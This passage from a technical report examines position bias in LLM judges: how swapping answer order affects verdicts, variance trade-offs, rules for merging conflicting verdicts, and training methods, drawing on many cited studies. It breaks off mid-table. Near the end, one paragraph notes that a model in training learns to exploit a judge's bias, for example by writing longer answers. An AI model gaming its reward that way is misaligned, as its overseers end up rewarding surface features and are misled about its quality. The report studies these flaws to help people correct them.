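Cai and colleagues tested how few swapped pairs are enough. They collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, in both orders, on three sets of answers that people had also compared. They then selected the five judges whose verdicts depended most on the order, including Claude Haiku 4.5. For each pair of models, they kept all the verdicts with one model first, but only 5% of those with the other first. They ranked the models using these verdicts and only 60 to 300 human votes, depending on the data set, and checked how well the rankings predicted other human votes.

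With so few swapped pairs, a method that pooled all the verdicts and ignored the order predicted the human votes much worse than it had with balanced orders. DIAL's predictions remained stable on all three data sets. Cai and colleagues then added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time, regardless of content. This made the pooled method's predictions even worse and also worsened those of a version of DIAL without b, but the full version's predictions remained stable. The comparison between the two versions of DIAL is the most informative because they differ only in whether they account for the order.

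A simulation with known order effects indicates how accurate DIAL is. In each pair, one model came first 75% of the time, and DIAL used 20,000 verdicts from four judges. Its estimates of b typically missed the true values by about 0.04, compared with 0.68 for a method that assumes b is zero.

Cai and colleagues' analysis of real verdicts left out ties, which made up about 7% to 11% of the verdicts. If a judge declared ties more often in one order than in the other, these estimates would miss that order effect.

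### Why the same approach fails for length

Xu and colleagues prove that, without further information, an evaluator cannot estimate a judge's preference for long answers in the same way, by adding a number for length to the model. If the judge prefers the long answers in a set, either they are better or the judge rewards length. Raising the quality scores of the long answers and lowering the bonus for length by the same amount leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so no number of comparisons can separate the two explanations.

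Unlike length, position isn't a property of the answer, so the same answer can come first in one comparison and second in another. In 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that the comparisons contained no information about the bonus for length, even when they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. They could measure the bonus once they wrote a short and a long version of each answer with the same content. Swapping the order of two answers likewise changes their positions without changing their content.

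Balancing the order therefore doesn't correct a judge's preference for longer answers. When Xu and colleagues combined the verdicts from both orders by majority vote, the share of the five correct answers that reached the top five stayed at 61%. Correcting for length raised it to 85%, but only because they had made length unrelated to quality in these answers. On real summaries, where people also tended to prefer the longer ones, the same correction made the selection worse.

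## Is one random order enough, or must each pair be judged in both?

One random order per pair is usually enough when the evaluator needs only an average over many pairs, and extra calls to the judge are more useful for new prompts than for repeating old ones with the responses swapped. If someone will act on the verdict for an individual pair, the judge needs to see both orders, because the evaluator can't tell from a single verdict whether the order decided it.

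### More prompts or both orders?

Suppose an evaluator can make M calls to a judge and wants to know how often model X beats model Y. Prompts are plentiful and independent, and the judge never declares a tie. Let w be X's win rate averaged over both orders, and let F be the flip rate.

With one random order, the M calls cover M prompts. Each verdict counts as 1 if X wins and 0 if it loses. One such result has a variance of w(1 − w), so the variance of the average is

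w(1 − w) / M

With both orders, the same calls cover only M/2 prompts. Each prompt now counts as 1 if X wins twice, 0 if it loses twice and 1/2 if the verdict flips. A flipped prompt gives X one of its two verdicts, so X wins twice on a share w − F/2 of the prompts. The average of the squared results is (w − F/2) + F/4, or w − F/4. Subtracting w² gives the variance for one prompt, w(1 − w) − F/4, and dividing by M/2 gives

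[2w(1 − w) − F/2] / M

Both designs estimate the same w, including any shrinkage of the better model's lead, so the one with the smaller variance is better. Judging in both orders wins only if

F > 2w(1 − w)

The right-hand side is the chance that the judge picks different winners on two different prompts. A second call on the same prompt is therefore more useful than a call on a new one only if the two verdicts on the same prompt disagree more often than verdicts on different prompts do.

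With w = 0.6 and F = 0.1, the variance is 0.24/M for one order and 0.43/M for both. At 1,000 calls, that means a standard error of 1.5 points against 2.1, and an evaluator using both orders would need about 1,790 calls to match the precision of 1,000 in one order. The threshold falls as the match becomes more lopsided, but so does the highest flip rate that is possible at all:

| X's win rate | Both orders are better if the flip rate exceeds | Highest possible flip rate |
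|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 80% | 32% | 40% |
| 90% | 18% | 20% |

The 2026 text judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested change their verdict on 4% to 15% of pairs when the order of the responses is swapped. For judges like these, judging each pair once in a random order is a better use of calls than judging it in both orders, unless one model wins more than nine times in ten.

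Judging each pair in one order works even better if each model goes first on exactly half the prompts, rather than by a coin toss for each prompt. Judging in both orders is then better only if the two verdicts on a prompt are negatively correlated, meaning that X is less likely to win in one order on the prompts where it wins in the other. Even a strong bias towards one position does not cause this. For example, suppose two models are equally good and the judge picks the second response in both orders on 80% of pairs, which is close to what Claude Haiku 4.5 did with summaries. With M judgments in total, the variance is 0.25/M with a coin toss for each prompt, 0.10/M with both orders, and 0.09/M with one exactly balanced order.

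For a judge with a weak bias, exactly balancing the orders adds little over randomizing them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared the two methods, using ten judgments of each item, and found nearly identical correlations with human ratings. Most of the possible gain came from the first three or so orders. The experiment changed the order of score options in a prompt, not the order of two answers, so it supports the point only by analogy.

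Ayyagari also provides direct evidence that the choice of prompts matters more than a judge's inconsistency. Resampling only the prompts reproduced almost all of the uncertainty about which neighbouring models on a leaderboard could be told apart. Adding the judge's run-to-run variation made only one more pair of models indistinguishable across seven combinations of judge and benchmark. The order of the responses was fixed throughout, so the result doesn't cover variation from random ordering.

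### When prompts are scarce

If the evaluator has only N prompts and cannot get more, judging each pair in both orders always lowers the variance, from w(1 − w)/N to [w(1 − w) − F/4]/N, but often only slightly. With w = 0.6 and F = 0.1, the variance falls by about 10% while the number of calls doubles.

If the budget allows a second call on each prompt, it is better to swap the answers than to resend the prompt unchanged. The same formula applies to a resent prompt, with F replaced by the share of verdicts that change on a repeat. For Claude Haiku 5.5, 9% of verdicts changed on a repeat and 15% changed after a swap, so the swapped call removes more of the variance.

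Judging each pair in both orders helps most when the result only needs to hold for the N prompts tested, as on a fixed benchmark. The choice of prompts then contributes no error. If the judge also gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same input, the only error left comes from the random choice of order, and judging in both orders eliminates it.

New prompts also cost money, because both models have to answer them. If a new prompt with its two answers costs as much as c calls to the judge, both orders give more precision for the same money when

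c > 4w(1 − w)/F − 2

In the running example, judging each pair twice makes sense only when c exceeds 7.6. Short chat answers are unlikely to cost that much, but long office tasks that two agents work through step by step easily could.

### A verdict on one pair

None of this helps someone who needs the right winner of a particular pair, for instance to decide which of two drafts to send to a customer. The judge described earlier picks the first answer on 30% of pairs, whatever the quality, and the better answer on the rest. With one random order per pair, it is right on about 85 of 100 pairs, but the evaluator can't tell which verdicts are wrong. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, it picks the same answer both times on 70 pairs, all correctly, and different answers on the other 30, so the evaluator knows which pairs are unresolved.

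Lukassen and colleagues make the same distinction. Flips may affect a ranking of models less than you would expect from how many there are, since close pairs contribute little to the ranking. But every flip matters when a single verdict decides which response passes a filter or receives a reward.

Matching verdicts in both orders show only that the order did not change the winner, not that the winner is the better response. A judge that picks at random will choose the same response in both orders half the time, and a judge that rewards length will choose the longer one both times.

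An evaluator with a typed decision model can save calls by rejudging a pair in the swapped order only when the model is unsure. Across most of Lukassen and colleagues' bias tests, verdicts with a probability below 0.7 made up about a quarter of the total but three in five of the flips. Rechecking them would find most of the unstable verdicts for about 25% more calls, if the pattern holds when only the order changes. The original order should still be random, because any position bias remains in the verdicts that aren't rechecked.

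### Four ways to combine two verdicts

Once the judge has seen both orders, the evaluator needs a rule for conflicts. Suppose a judge returns these probabilities for answers X and Y:

| Order | X is better | Y is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Y first | 30% | 55% | 15% |

X wins in one order and Y in the other. Four rules turn this into a result:

| Rule | Result for this pair | Effect on ties | Effect on the sample |
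|---|---|---|---|
| Call any disagreement a tie | tie | adds one for every flip | keeps every pair |
| Average the probabilities | X 55%, Y 30%, tie 15% | adds almost none | keeps every pair |
| Take the smaller probability and rescale | X 60%, Y 10%, tie 30% | makes ties likelier when the orders conflict | keeps every pair |
| Discard the pair | none | adds none | loses mainly close pairs |

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues adopted the rule for MT-Bench that a disagreement counts as a tie, and this is still standard advice, for example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The rule needs only the two verdicts, so it works with any judge. If each tie counts as half a win, the average is the same as when every verdict is counted separately, because a flip gives each model one win out of two. The average changes only if the evaluator counts ties differently.

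Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders uses more information because it takes into account how strongly the judge prefers each answer. If the judge strongly prefers X in one order and only slightly prefers Y in the other, the average reflects that difference. This method requires probabilities, which typed decision models provide but many text judges do not. If the position bias is strong and symmetrical, say 90% for whichever answer comes first and 5% each for the other answer and a tie, the average is 47.5% for X, 47.5% for Y and only 5% for a tie.

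If we take the smaller probability instead, X, Y and the tie each get 5% in that case, which becomes a third each after rescaling. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, used this rule to check whether ChatGPT gave stereotyped answers depending on the user's name. The judge saw two answers to the same request and decided whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man, for example, would reflect a harmful stereotype. It strongly favoured option A or B over the option that there was no such stereotype, even after a swap.

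Using the smaller of the two orders' probabilities gives a stereotype a high score only if the judge finds it in both orders. This caution suits a search for something rare, as harmful gender stereotypes were, with a net rate below 0.1% over random English prompts. Eloundou and colleagues found that other ways of combining the orders gave similar overall results.

Discarding the pair looks cautious but exaggerates the better model's lead. With w = 0.6 and F = 0.1, X wins both times on 55% of pairs and loses both times on 35%, so its win rate on the remaining pairs is 61%. The distortion can be much larger. In the model with a quality gap d and an order effect b, and with independent verdicts in the two orders, the log-odds that X wins twice rather than losing twice are

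(d + b) + (d − b) = 2d

Among the pairs that remain, the order effect cancels but the quality gap, d, doubles. When d = 1, an answer that should win 73% of the time wins 88% of these pairs.

The treatment of ties can change what an experiment seems to show. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) combined four verdicts on each pair, two in each order. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, the individual verdicts became more repeatable, but more pairs ended in two-to-two ties. A mathematical model in the paper shows how position bias can cause this. A judge that usually favors one position does so every time at the lower temperature, so the votes from the two orders cancel.

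The estimated effect of the lower temperature on accuracy differed by 9.84 points between counting two-two splits as no answer and deciding them by coin toss. A coin toss is right half the time, so the share of two-two splits must have been about 20 points higher at the lower temperature.

### When a tie cannot be right

In an experiment by Soumik (2026), the tie rule helped somewhat on one benchmark and did harm on another. Soumik's paper shares the main title *Judging the Judges* with the paper by Shi and colleagues. Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias, using five judges from 2024 and 2025. One method judged each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. The table compares this method with a single verdict from the same simple prompt, on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, where each pair has one clearly better answer and one with superficial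 appeal.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement, one order → both | MT-Bench ties, one order → both | LLMBar agreement, one order → both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 66.7% | 3% → 14% | 83.5% → 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 58.8% | 24% → 33% | 74.0% → 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 66.5% | 4% → 21% | 73.4% → 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 68.0% | 4% → 17% | 66.5% → 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 68.2% | 4% → 13% | 80.0% → 78.5% |

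Agreement rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench and fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar. Most of this difference comes from the labels. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, far more than four of the five judges did in one order, so some of the added ties were correct. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong, so turning a flip into a tie can make a correct verdict wrong but can't correct a wrong one. Agreement can therefore only fall, apart from chance differences between runs.

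Soumik advises against judging in both orders on benchmarks like LLMBar, but the results are evidence against declaring a tie when the two verdicts disagree, rather than against judging twice. If the verdict flips with the order, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so a single random order scores half a point on average, while a tie counted as an error scores nothing. Averaging the probabilities from both orders or breaking the tie with another call would avoid that loss.

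On LLMBar, asking for step-by-step analysis in a single order did better than judging in both orders, at half the price. It raised agreement for four judges and left Gemini 2.5 Pro unchanged. Claude's agreement rose from 74.0% to 87.0%. On MT-Bench, Claude did best, at 69.5%, when it used both orders, a scoring rubric and step-by-step analysis. Ties then made up 12% of its results, compared with 33% when it used both orders alone.

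The counts give little support for Soumik's interpretation of this, which is that the stronger prompt made the verdicts more consistent between orders. Claude also declared far fewer ties in a single order when it had to reason (4% instead of 24%). Three of the other four judges had slightly more ties with the combined prompt than with the swap alone.

### How much accuracy both orders add

Averaging avoids the problem with ties and removes position bias by construction, but it still makes most judges only slightly more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders for eight typed decision models, on the same 439 pairs they used to measure position bias. The change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 points for Kev to +3.8 for Tev1, which was the only gain whose 95% interval excluded zero (0.6 to 7.2 points).

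Averaging the two orders adds little because it can change the result only on pairs whose verdict flips with the order, and a single verdict is already right on half of those. Tev1's verdict flipped on 25% of pairs, so choosing correctly on all of them would have added 12.5 points. The actual gain of 3.8 points means that the average was right on roughly 65% of the flipped pairs. For Kev, it was no better than chance. Flipped pairs are mostly hard for the judge, and showing them in another order doesn't make it better at telling the answers apart.

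Typed decision models cost so little to run that doubling the expense is rarely an obstacle. Averaging their judgments over both orders is sensible even without a clear gain in accuracy, because it stops the order from deciding individual cases.

### Repeating only the pairs in conflict

Another way to settle a conflict is to ask the model repeatedly, and *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this with fewer calls. The Spotify researchers tested three unnamed language models on pairs of search results and pairs of chat answers. Their benchmark for accuracy was a majority vote over 24 calls, 12 in each order. Further calls brought no improvement.

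They found that at least one of the two orders gave the same verdict all 12 times on all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and data set. They suggest that a verdict is stable when the judge's preference for an answer agrees with its preference for a position, and varies when the two conflict.

This suggests a stopping rule. The evaluator asks the judge once in each order and stops if one answer has more votes. If the votes are tied, the evaluator asks again in both orders. Suppose X wins every time it comes first, while the verdicts with Y first are Y, Y and then X. The count is two to two after two rounds and four to two after the third, so the evaluator stops and picks X. More rounds would be unlikely to give Y a majority, because X keeps winning when it comes first.

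The average number of calls per pair was far below 24:

| Method | Chat answers, models 1 / 2 / 3 | Search results, models 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first majority | 3.6 / 3.3 / 9.4 | 3.6 / 3.1 / 4.8 |
| Same, with a limit based on confidence | 2.7 / 2.6 / 4.7 | 2.7 / 2.4 / 2.9 |

Stopping at the first majority used 81% fewer calls than the full vote and was just as accurate. The version with a limit on rounds used 87% fewer and was slightly less accurate. It uses the judge's stated confidence to estimate how lopsided the full vote would be, and allows fewer rounds when the estimate is more lopsided, because such a vote should produce a winner early. If the count is still level at the limit, the pair counts as a tie. Both methods were clearly more accurate than asking once in each order.

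The method works because the judges' verdicts varied when they were asked again. If a judge always picks the first answer in both orders, the count stays level until the limit, and 24 calls produce the same tie as two. On chat answers, Model 3 had the strongest preference for the first place and needed the most calls. Most typed decision models repeat nearly all their verdicts, so asking them again would waste money, and averaging their probabilities over the two orders gives a verdict in two calls.

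The extra calls, which go to the close pairs, are also meant to improve individual verdicts rather than averages. An evaluator who wants only a win rate would do better to use those calls on new prompts. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) applies a similar idea to scores for single answers. It divides a fixed number of calls among the answers according to how much each answer's score varies, to make the least certain score as accurate as possible.

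## What does random placement in training teach a judge?

Random placement in training teaches a judge that an answer's position is unrelated to its quality, but it does not reliably teach the judge to give the same verdict after two answers swap places. Developers randomize the order during training to keep the judge from learning a positional preference that would affect all its later verdicts, whereas evaluators randomize it so that errors cancel in an average.

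### What an unbalanced order rewards

The training data usually consist of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. For each pair, the model gives a probability to each possible label, and training lowers a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Suppose the better answer comes first in a share s of the pairs, and the model looks only at position. It then has to give the first answer the same probability q of being better in every pair, and its average loss is

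−s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = s, where it equals

−s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

| Share of pairs with the better answer first | Lowest loss from position alone | Saving over a 50% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.69 |

CALM and RewardBench always put the better answer first, so a model could get a perfect score by choosing the first answer every time, without reading either one. Both are test sets, but training data arranged the same way would teach a judge only to choose the first answer.

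A model that does read the answers would still learn the preference. If position is otherwise unrelated to content, the best prediction, in log-odds, is the value based on content plus ln(s/(1 − s)). This added term is the order effect b from the statistical model of verdicts. When s = 0.8, b is 1.39, so the judge would pick the first of two equal answers 80% of the time.

Training on balanced data, by contrast, penalizes a general preference for either position, including one that the model already had. When the better answer is equally often first and second, an order effect of 1.39 gives an average loss of 0.92 on pairs that the judge can't tell apart, compared with 0.69 for a judge that gives both answers 50%.

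The effect of shuffling the answers depends on when the developer does it. If human annotators favour the answer they see first, as those in *PRIMEAPE* may have done, shuffling only before they label the pairs leaves too many preferred answers in first position. Shuffling again after labelling spreads the preferred answers roughly evenly across both positions. The annotators' mistakes remain, but a model can no longer predict them from the order.

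### Why one order per pair may not be enough

In a data set with one random order per pair, the better answer comes first in half the pairs, but for any single prompt it is always in the same position. A large model can memorize that position for each prompt and bring its loss to zero without comparing the answers. If the developer then swapped the answers in every pair, this model would get all of them wrong.

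Swap augmentation prevents this by including each pair in both orders, with the label adjusted to match. The share is then 50% for every prompt, and memorizing a position for each prompt does no better than guessing. Redrawing the order on every pass through the data has nearly the same effect. After four passes, only one pair in eight would have appeared in the same order every time.

With an unlimited supply of new pairs, it would be enough to show each pair once in a random order, because the model would never see a memorized prompt again and the best prediction would depend only on the content. Swap augmentation should therefore matter most when the data set is small and the model passes over it repeatedly.

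### Penalizing inconsistent probabilities

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, go further. Their judge, a reward model built at ByteDance, answers yes or no when asked whether one response is better than another. They put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and add a penalty for probabilities that disagree. If p₁ is the judge's probability that X is better when X comes first, and p₂ is the same probability when Y comes first, the penalty for the pair is

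0.1 × (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose X is better, and the judge gives it 80% in one order and 40% in the other. The penalty is 0.1 × 0.4², or 0.016. The ordinary loss already discourages this inconsistency, because it averages 0.57 over the two orders but would be 0.51 if the judge gave X 60% both times. In this example, the explicit penalty therefore adds little to the effect of swap augmentation. Xu and colleagues kept the penalty's weight small to preserve some difference between the positions.

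A developer could also apply the penalty to pairs without labels because, unlike the ordinary loss, it doesn't depend on which answer is better. But it can't replace the ordinary loss, because a judge that gives every answer a 50% chance of being better would incur no penalty.

After training on 261,760 human-labelled comparisons, the judge was almost equally accurate in both orders on familiar material (68.3% and 68.4%). On unfamiliar prompts, its accuracy was 74.4% in one order and 70.5% in the other, so some order effect remained despite swap augmentation and the penalty. The experiments didn't include a judge trained without the penalty, so they can't show how much it helped.

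### Rewarding verdicts that are right in both orders

Judges that reason before a verdict often learn by reinforcement learning instead. The model writes a judgment, earns a reward if the verdict is correct, and becomes more likely to write judgments like those that earned more. A reward for each correct verdict has a weakness that the logarithmic loss doesn't have. On a pair that the judge can't tell apart, it gives no reason to be consistent:

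| What the judge does on such a pair | Flip rate | Average reward per correct verdict | Average reward if both must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Guesses an answer and keeps to it in both orders | 0% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Swap augmentation alone doesn't change the third column. A reward given only when the judge is right in both orders, as in the last column, favours consistency. But it encourages consistent guessing as much as it discourages position bias, so the flip rate can fall without the judge getting better at comparing answers.

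Training can also fail to correct a strong preference for one position. The studies below mostly use group relative policy optimization, which samples several judgments for one prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the judge picks the first answer in every sample, all the rewards are equal, so none is above average and the judge learns nothing from that prompt. The reward for being right in both orders doesn't help, because it is zero every time. The judge can still improve on such a pair by learning from other pairs, where its verdicts vary.

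### One order, both orders and a consistency reward compared

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these options on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The training data contained 22,000 pairs, 17,000 from real chat prompts and 5,000 from mathematics problems. The pairs were synthetic, so the correct verdict was known. For the chat prompts, a language model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, which gave a worse answer to the original question. This technique comes from *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), which trained a judge on its own written reasoning.

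One version of the judge was trained on each pair in a single random order, another was trained on both orders, and a third was trained on both orders but rewarded only if it was correct in both. The table shows results on PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs with checkable answers, and JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs.

| Judge | PPE: accuracy in each order | PPE: right in both | PPE: flip rate | JudgeBench: right in both | JudgeBench: flip rate |
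|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7%, 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| One random order | 58.3%, 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Both orders | 59.2%, 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Both orders, reward only if right in both | 58.4%, 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

Training with one random order lowered the flip rate on PPE by 7 points. Adding the other order (swap augmentation) made no further difference there. It seems to have helped on JudgeBench, but the improvement of about 5 points is 18 pairs, which could be chance. PPE is the larger test and therefore better evidence, and its results suggest that swap augmentation added little to random placement in this case.

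Rewarding the judge for being right in both orders lowered its flip rate on PPE by 8 points. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose by about 5 points, and the share it got wrong in both rose by about 3. These two figures are approximate because the published numbers don't add up exactly. Accuracy in each order hardly changed, so the judge became more consistent without becoming much better at telling the answers apart, as the table of rewards would suggest.

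A judge can have a low flip rate and still often be wrong. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs by a different method, flipped on only 25.7% of the PPE pairs, fewer than any of the three J1 versions, but it was wrong in both orders on about 37%.

All three versions had position bias. On JudgeBench, each was 11 to 12 points more accurate in one order than in the other. The judge trained on both orders did better with the original order, and the other two did better with the swapped one. Balanced training data evidently did not determine which position the judge would favour on new and difficult questions. A larger judge, with 70 billion parameters and training on both orders, still flipped on 21.9% of the PPE pairs.

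Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a judge that scores one answer at a time. On the PPE pairs, its advantage over the best pairwise judge of the same size was more in consistency than in accuracy. It gave the better answer a higher score on 53.8% of pairs and tied on 9.4%, while the pairwise judge was right in both orders on 43.9%. If a coin toss decided the ties, the scoring judge would be right on 58.5% of pairs, almost the same as the pairwise judge in a single random order.

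### A judge that shuffling may have helped

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* credits shuffling the answers during training with greatly reducing position bias in its judge, Rubric-ARM, which compares answers using criteria that a companion model writes for each question. The researchers checked for this bias by testing several judges on the same pairs in original, reversed and random order. Their results table covers two tests of whether answers follow precise instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs.

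| Judge | PPE-IFEval: original, opposite, random | IFBench: original, opposite, random |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6%, 75.8%, 51.0% | 30.2%, 74.2%, 53.2% |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8%, 50.4%, 55.2% | 53.8%, 54.1%, 55.2% |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8%, 67.2%, 67.0% | 66.4%, 64.4%, 65.4% |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8%, 71.0%, 70.8% | 65.3%, 66.9%, 65.9% |

The score of RRM-7B, a reasoning judge from another team, fell from 75.8% to 29.6% when the researchers changed only the order of the responses, so at least 46% of its verdicts must have changed. With a random order it scored 51.0%, which would look like guessing. Random placement at test time gave a fair average but hid the reason for the poor score.

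Rubric-ARM is much less sensitive to order than RRM-7B, but the comparison doesn't show that shuffling is the reason. The researchers tested the judges on different orders but didn't compare training with and without shuffling, and the judges also differ in their base models, data and methods. Rubric-RM is the closest comparison because it also relies on written criteria. Its accuracy varied only slightly more than Rubric-ARM's, although it had no reinforcement learning. Either judge could still change its verdict on many pairs when the order changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy. A proper test would train Rubric-ARM with and without shuffling and change nothing else.

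### Ordinary training can leave the flip rate unchanged

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, compared ordinary reinforcement learning on labelled pairs with a method that needs no human labels. Their method samples eight judgments of a pair and combines the majority verdict with verdicts from earlier rounds of training. It uses the result as the label, and adds a small reward for explanations that resemble one another. They tested Qwen3-4B before and after each kind of training:

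| Judge | RewardBench: ordinary accuracy | RewardBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.6% | 69.7% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 80.0% | 71.4% | 51.1% |
| ConsistRM | 80.3% | 74.2% | 56.1% |

Averaged over the two tests, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 1.4 points with ordinary training and by 5.3 with ConsistRM. The RewardBench figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the verdict flips when the order is reversed, because accuracy averaged over the two orders equals the share of pairs judged correctly in both plus half the share that flip. If the ordinary accuracy is close to that average, the flip rate was about 18% before training, 17% after ordinary training and 12% after ConsistRM. Ordinary training therefore seems to have made the judge slightly more accurate but hardly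 changed its sensitivity to order.

It is unclear why ConsistRM did better, since its rewards don't depend on comparing verdicts across the two orders. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict in every sample and earn the full reward for its verdicts. Liang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training teaches shallow associations on hard examples, and that their method supplies more suitable labels. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

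Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate labelled verdicts, lowered the share of JudgeBench pairs judged correctly in both orders from 50.0% to 43.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 54.3% to 51.7% for Qwen3-8B. Training on more labelled pairs doesn't necessarily make a judge more reliable when the responses are swapped.

### A preference that drifted towards 50%

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, tracked a judge's position preference during training. To build a judge for creative writing, they first collected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments on 1,000 pairs of texts, with each pair shown in both orders. Claude gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the resulting 1,000 examples.

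These examples were balanced and contained no inconsistent verdicts, yet the fine-tuned judge favoured the second text. Presumably a thousand balanced examples were too few to remove this preference, or the judge applied it to pairs unlike those in the examples. During reinforcement learning on balanced data, the share of verdicts for the first text then drifted towards 50%, as expected from the loss calculation.

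How often the judge chose the first text still varied from batch to batch. Jia and colleagues treated this variation as remaining position bias and changed the weight of correct verdicts to reduce it. If the judge chose the first text in 60 of 100 comparisons, a correct verdict for the first text counted 0.8 times as much as usual, and one for the second counted 1.2 times as much. The variation visibly decreased.

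Some of that variation may have been harmless. Even a perfect judge's share will vary unless the better text comes first in exactly half the pairs in each batch. In random batches of 128 pairs, the standard deviation of that share would be about 4.4 percentage points. A share near 50% is weak evidence of a judge's ability. The finished judge was right on only 57.5% of pairs in one test of Chinese writing and 54.8% in another.

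The researchers had to stop training early because they discarded prompts on which the judge's samples were all right or all wrong. Late in training, this removed more than 95% of the prompts. The discarded prompts would have included any pair on which the judge always chose the same position.

### Training against several biases at once

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat order as one of several superficial features that a judge should learn to ignore. After supervised fine-tuning, they train the judge with direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred and rejected outputs are a good and a bad judgment of the same answers, presented with changes in order, length, formatting or style of reasoning. A final stage rewards the judge when its scores for individual answers are consistent with its comparisons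 between them.

Leaving out the middle stage lowered the judge's agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test from 76.8% to 75.7%. Agreement also fell from 78.8% to 77.6% on the JudgeLM test, and from 71.5% to 68.2% on the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built with the same process as their training data. The loss was largest on that benchmark, where one would expect the training to help most. The stage seems useful, but these figures combine the effects of all the changes, and a judge could also agree with the labels more often for reasons unrelated to order.

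### When the judge supplies the labels

Position bias can also pass from a judge to a model trained on its verdicts. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) replaced human preference labels with labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model. They found position bias, especially in smaller versions of the model, so they had it compare every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used its scores to train a model that wrote summaries.

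Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model without this training 71% of the time. When the labels came from people, the figure was 73%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Labels averaged over both orders can evidently be good enough for training, though the comparison doesn't show how much the averaging contributed.

A simple example shows what the order does to such labels. Suppose again that a judge picks the first answer on 30% of pairs, whatever the quality, and the better answer on the rest. The pairs contain one answer from model A and one from model B:

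| Order during labelling | Correct labels when A is better | Correct labels when B is better |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 100% | 70% |
| Random | 85% | 85% |

If the order is fixed, the reward model can learn to favour whatever distinguishes A's answers, such as their tone or layout. Random order still produces wrong labels, but the errors are unrelated to the source of the answers, so the reward model learns to prefer the better answer, though more weakly. Averaging both orders also gives the correct answer an average label of 85%, but with less noise, because the 30% of pairs that flip get a label of 50% instead of a random winner.

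Random placement is unnecessary when both answers are independent samples from the same model, as in Rubric-ARM's preference training. The order in which they were generated is already random, so neither position systematically receives a different kind of answer. Rubric-ARM still checks both orders and keeps only the pairs with matching verdicts. This removes errors caused by the order, but the discarded pairs are mainly close ones, so the model learns mostly from clear differences.

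*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an AI evaluator's reward as the true reward plus a bias that depends on the response, such as a preference for long or confident answers. More data doesn't cancel this bias, and the model in training learns to exploit it, for example by writing longer answers. Position bias is less dangerous under random placement because the model can't choose where the judge will see its answers, so the order effect adds noise but gives the model nothing to exploit.

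### Why responses in one group should share a position

In reinforcement learning, that noise can be large or absent depending on how the trainer draws the order. Suppose the model writes several responses to one prompt, and a judge compares each of them with the same reference answer. Let qᵢ be the reward that response i deserves. Being first adds e to the reward and being second subtracts e, so the reward is

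Rᵢ = qᵢ + e zᵢ

where zᵢ is +1 for first place and −1 for second. Group relative policy optimization subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves

Rᵢ − R̄ = (qᵢ − q̄) + e(zᵢ − z̄)

If every response has the same position, zᵢ equals z̄ and the order effect disappears. If the trainer draws a position for each response separately, the last term averages zero over many draws but not in a particular group. The next table uses four responses and e = 0.15, so moving from second place to first raises the reward by 0.30. In the random draw, responses 2 and 3 come first.

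| Response | Deserved reward | Reward minus average, all first | Reward with a separate draw | Reward minus average, separate draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
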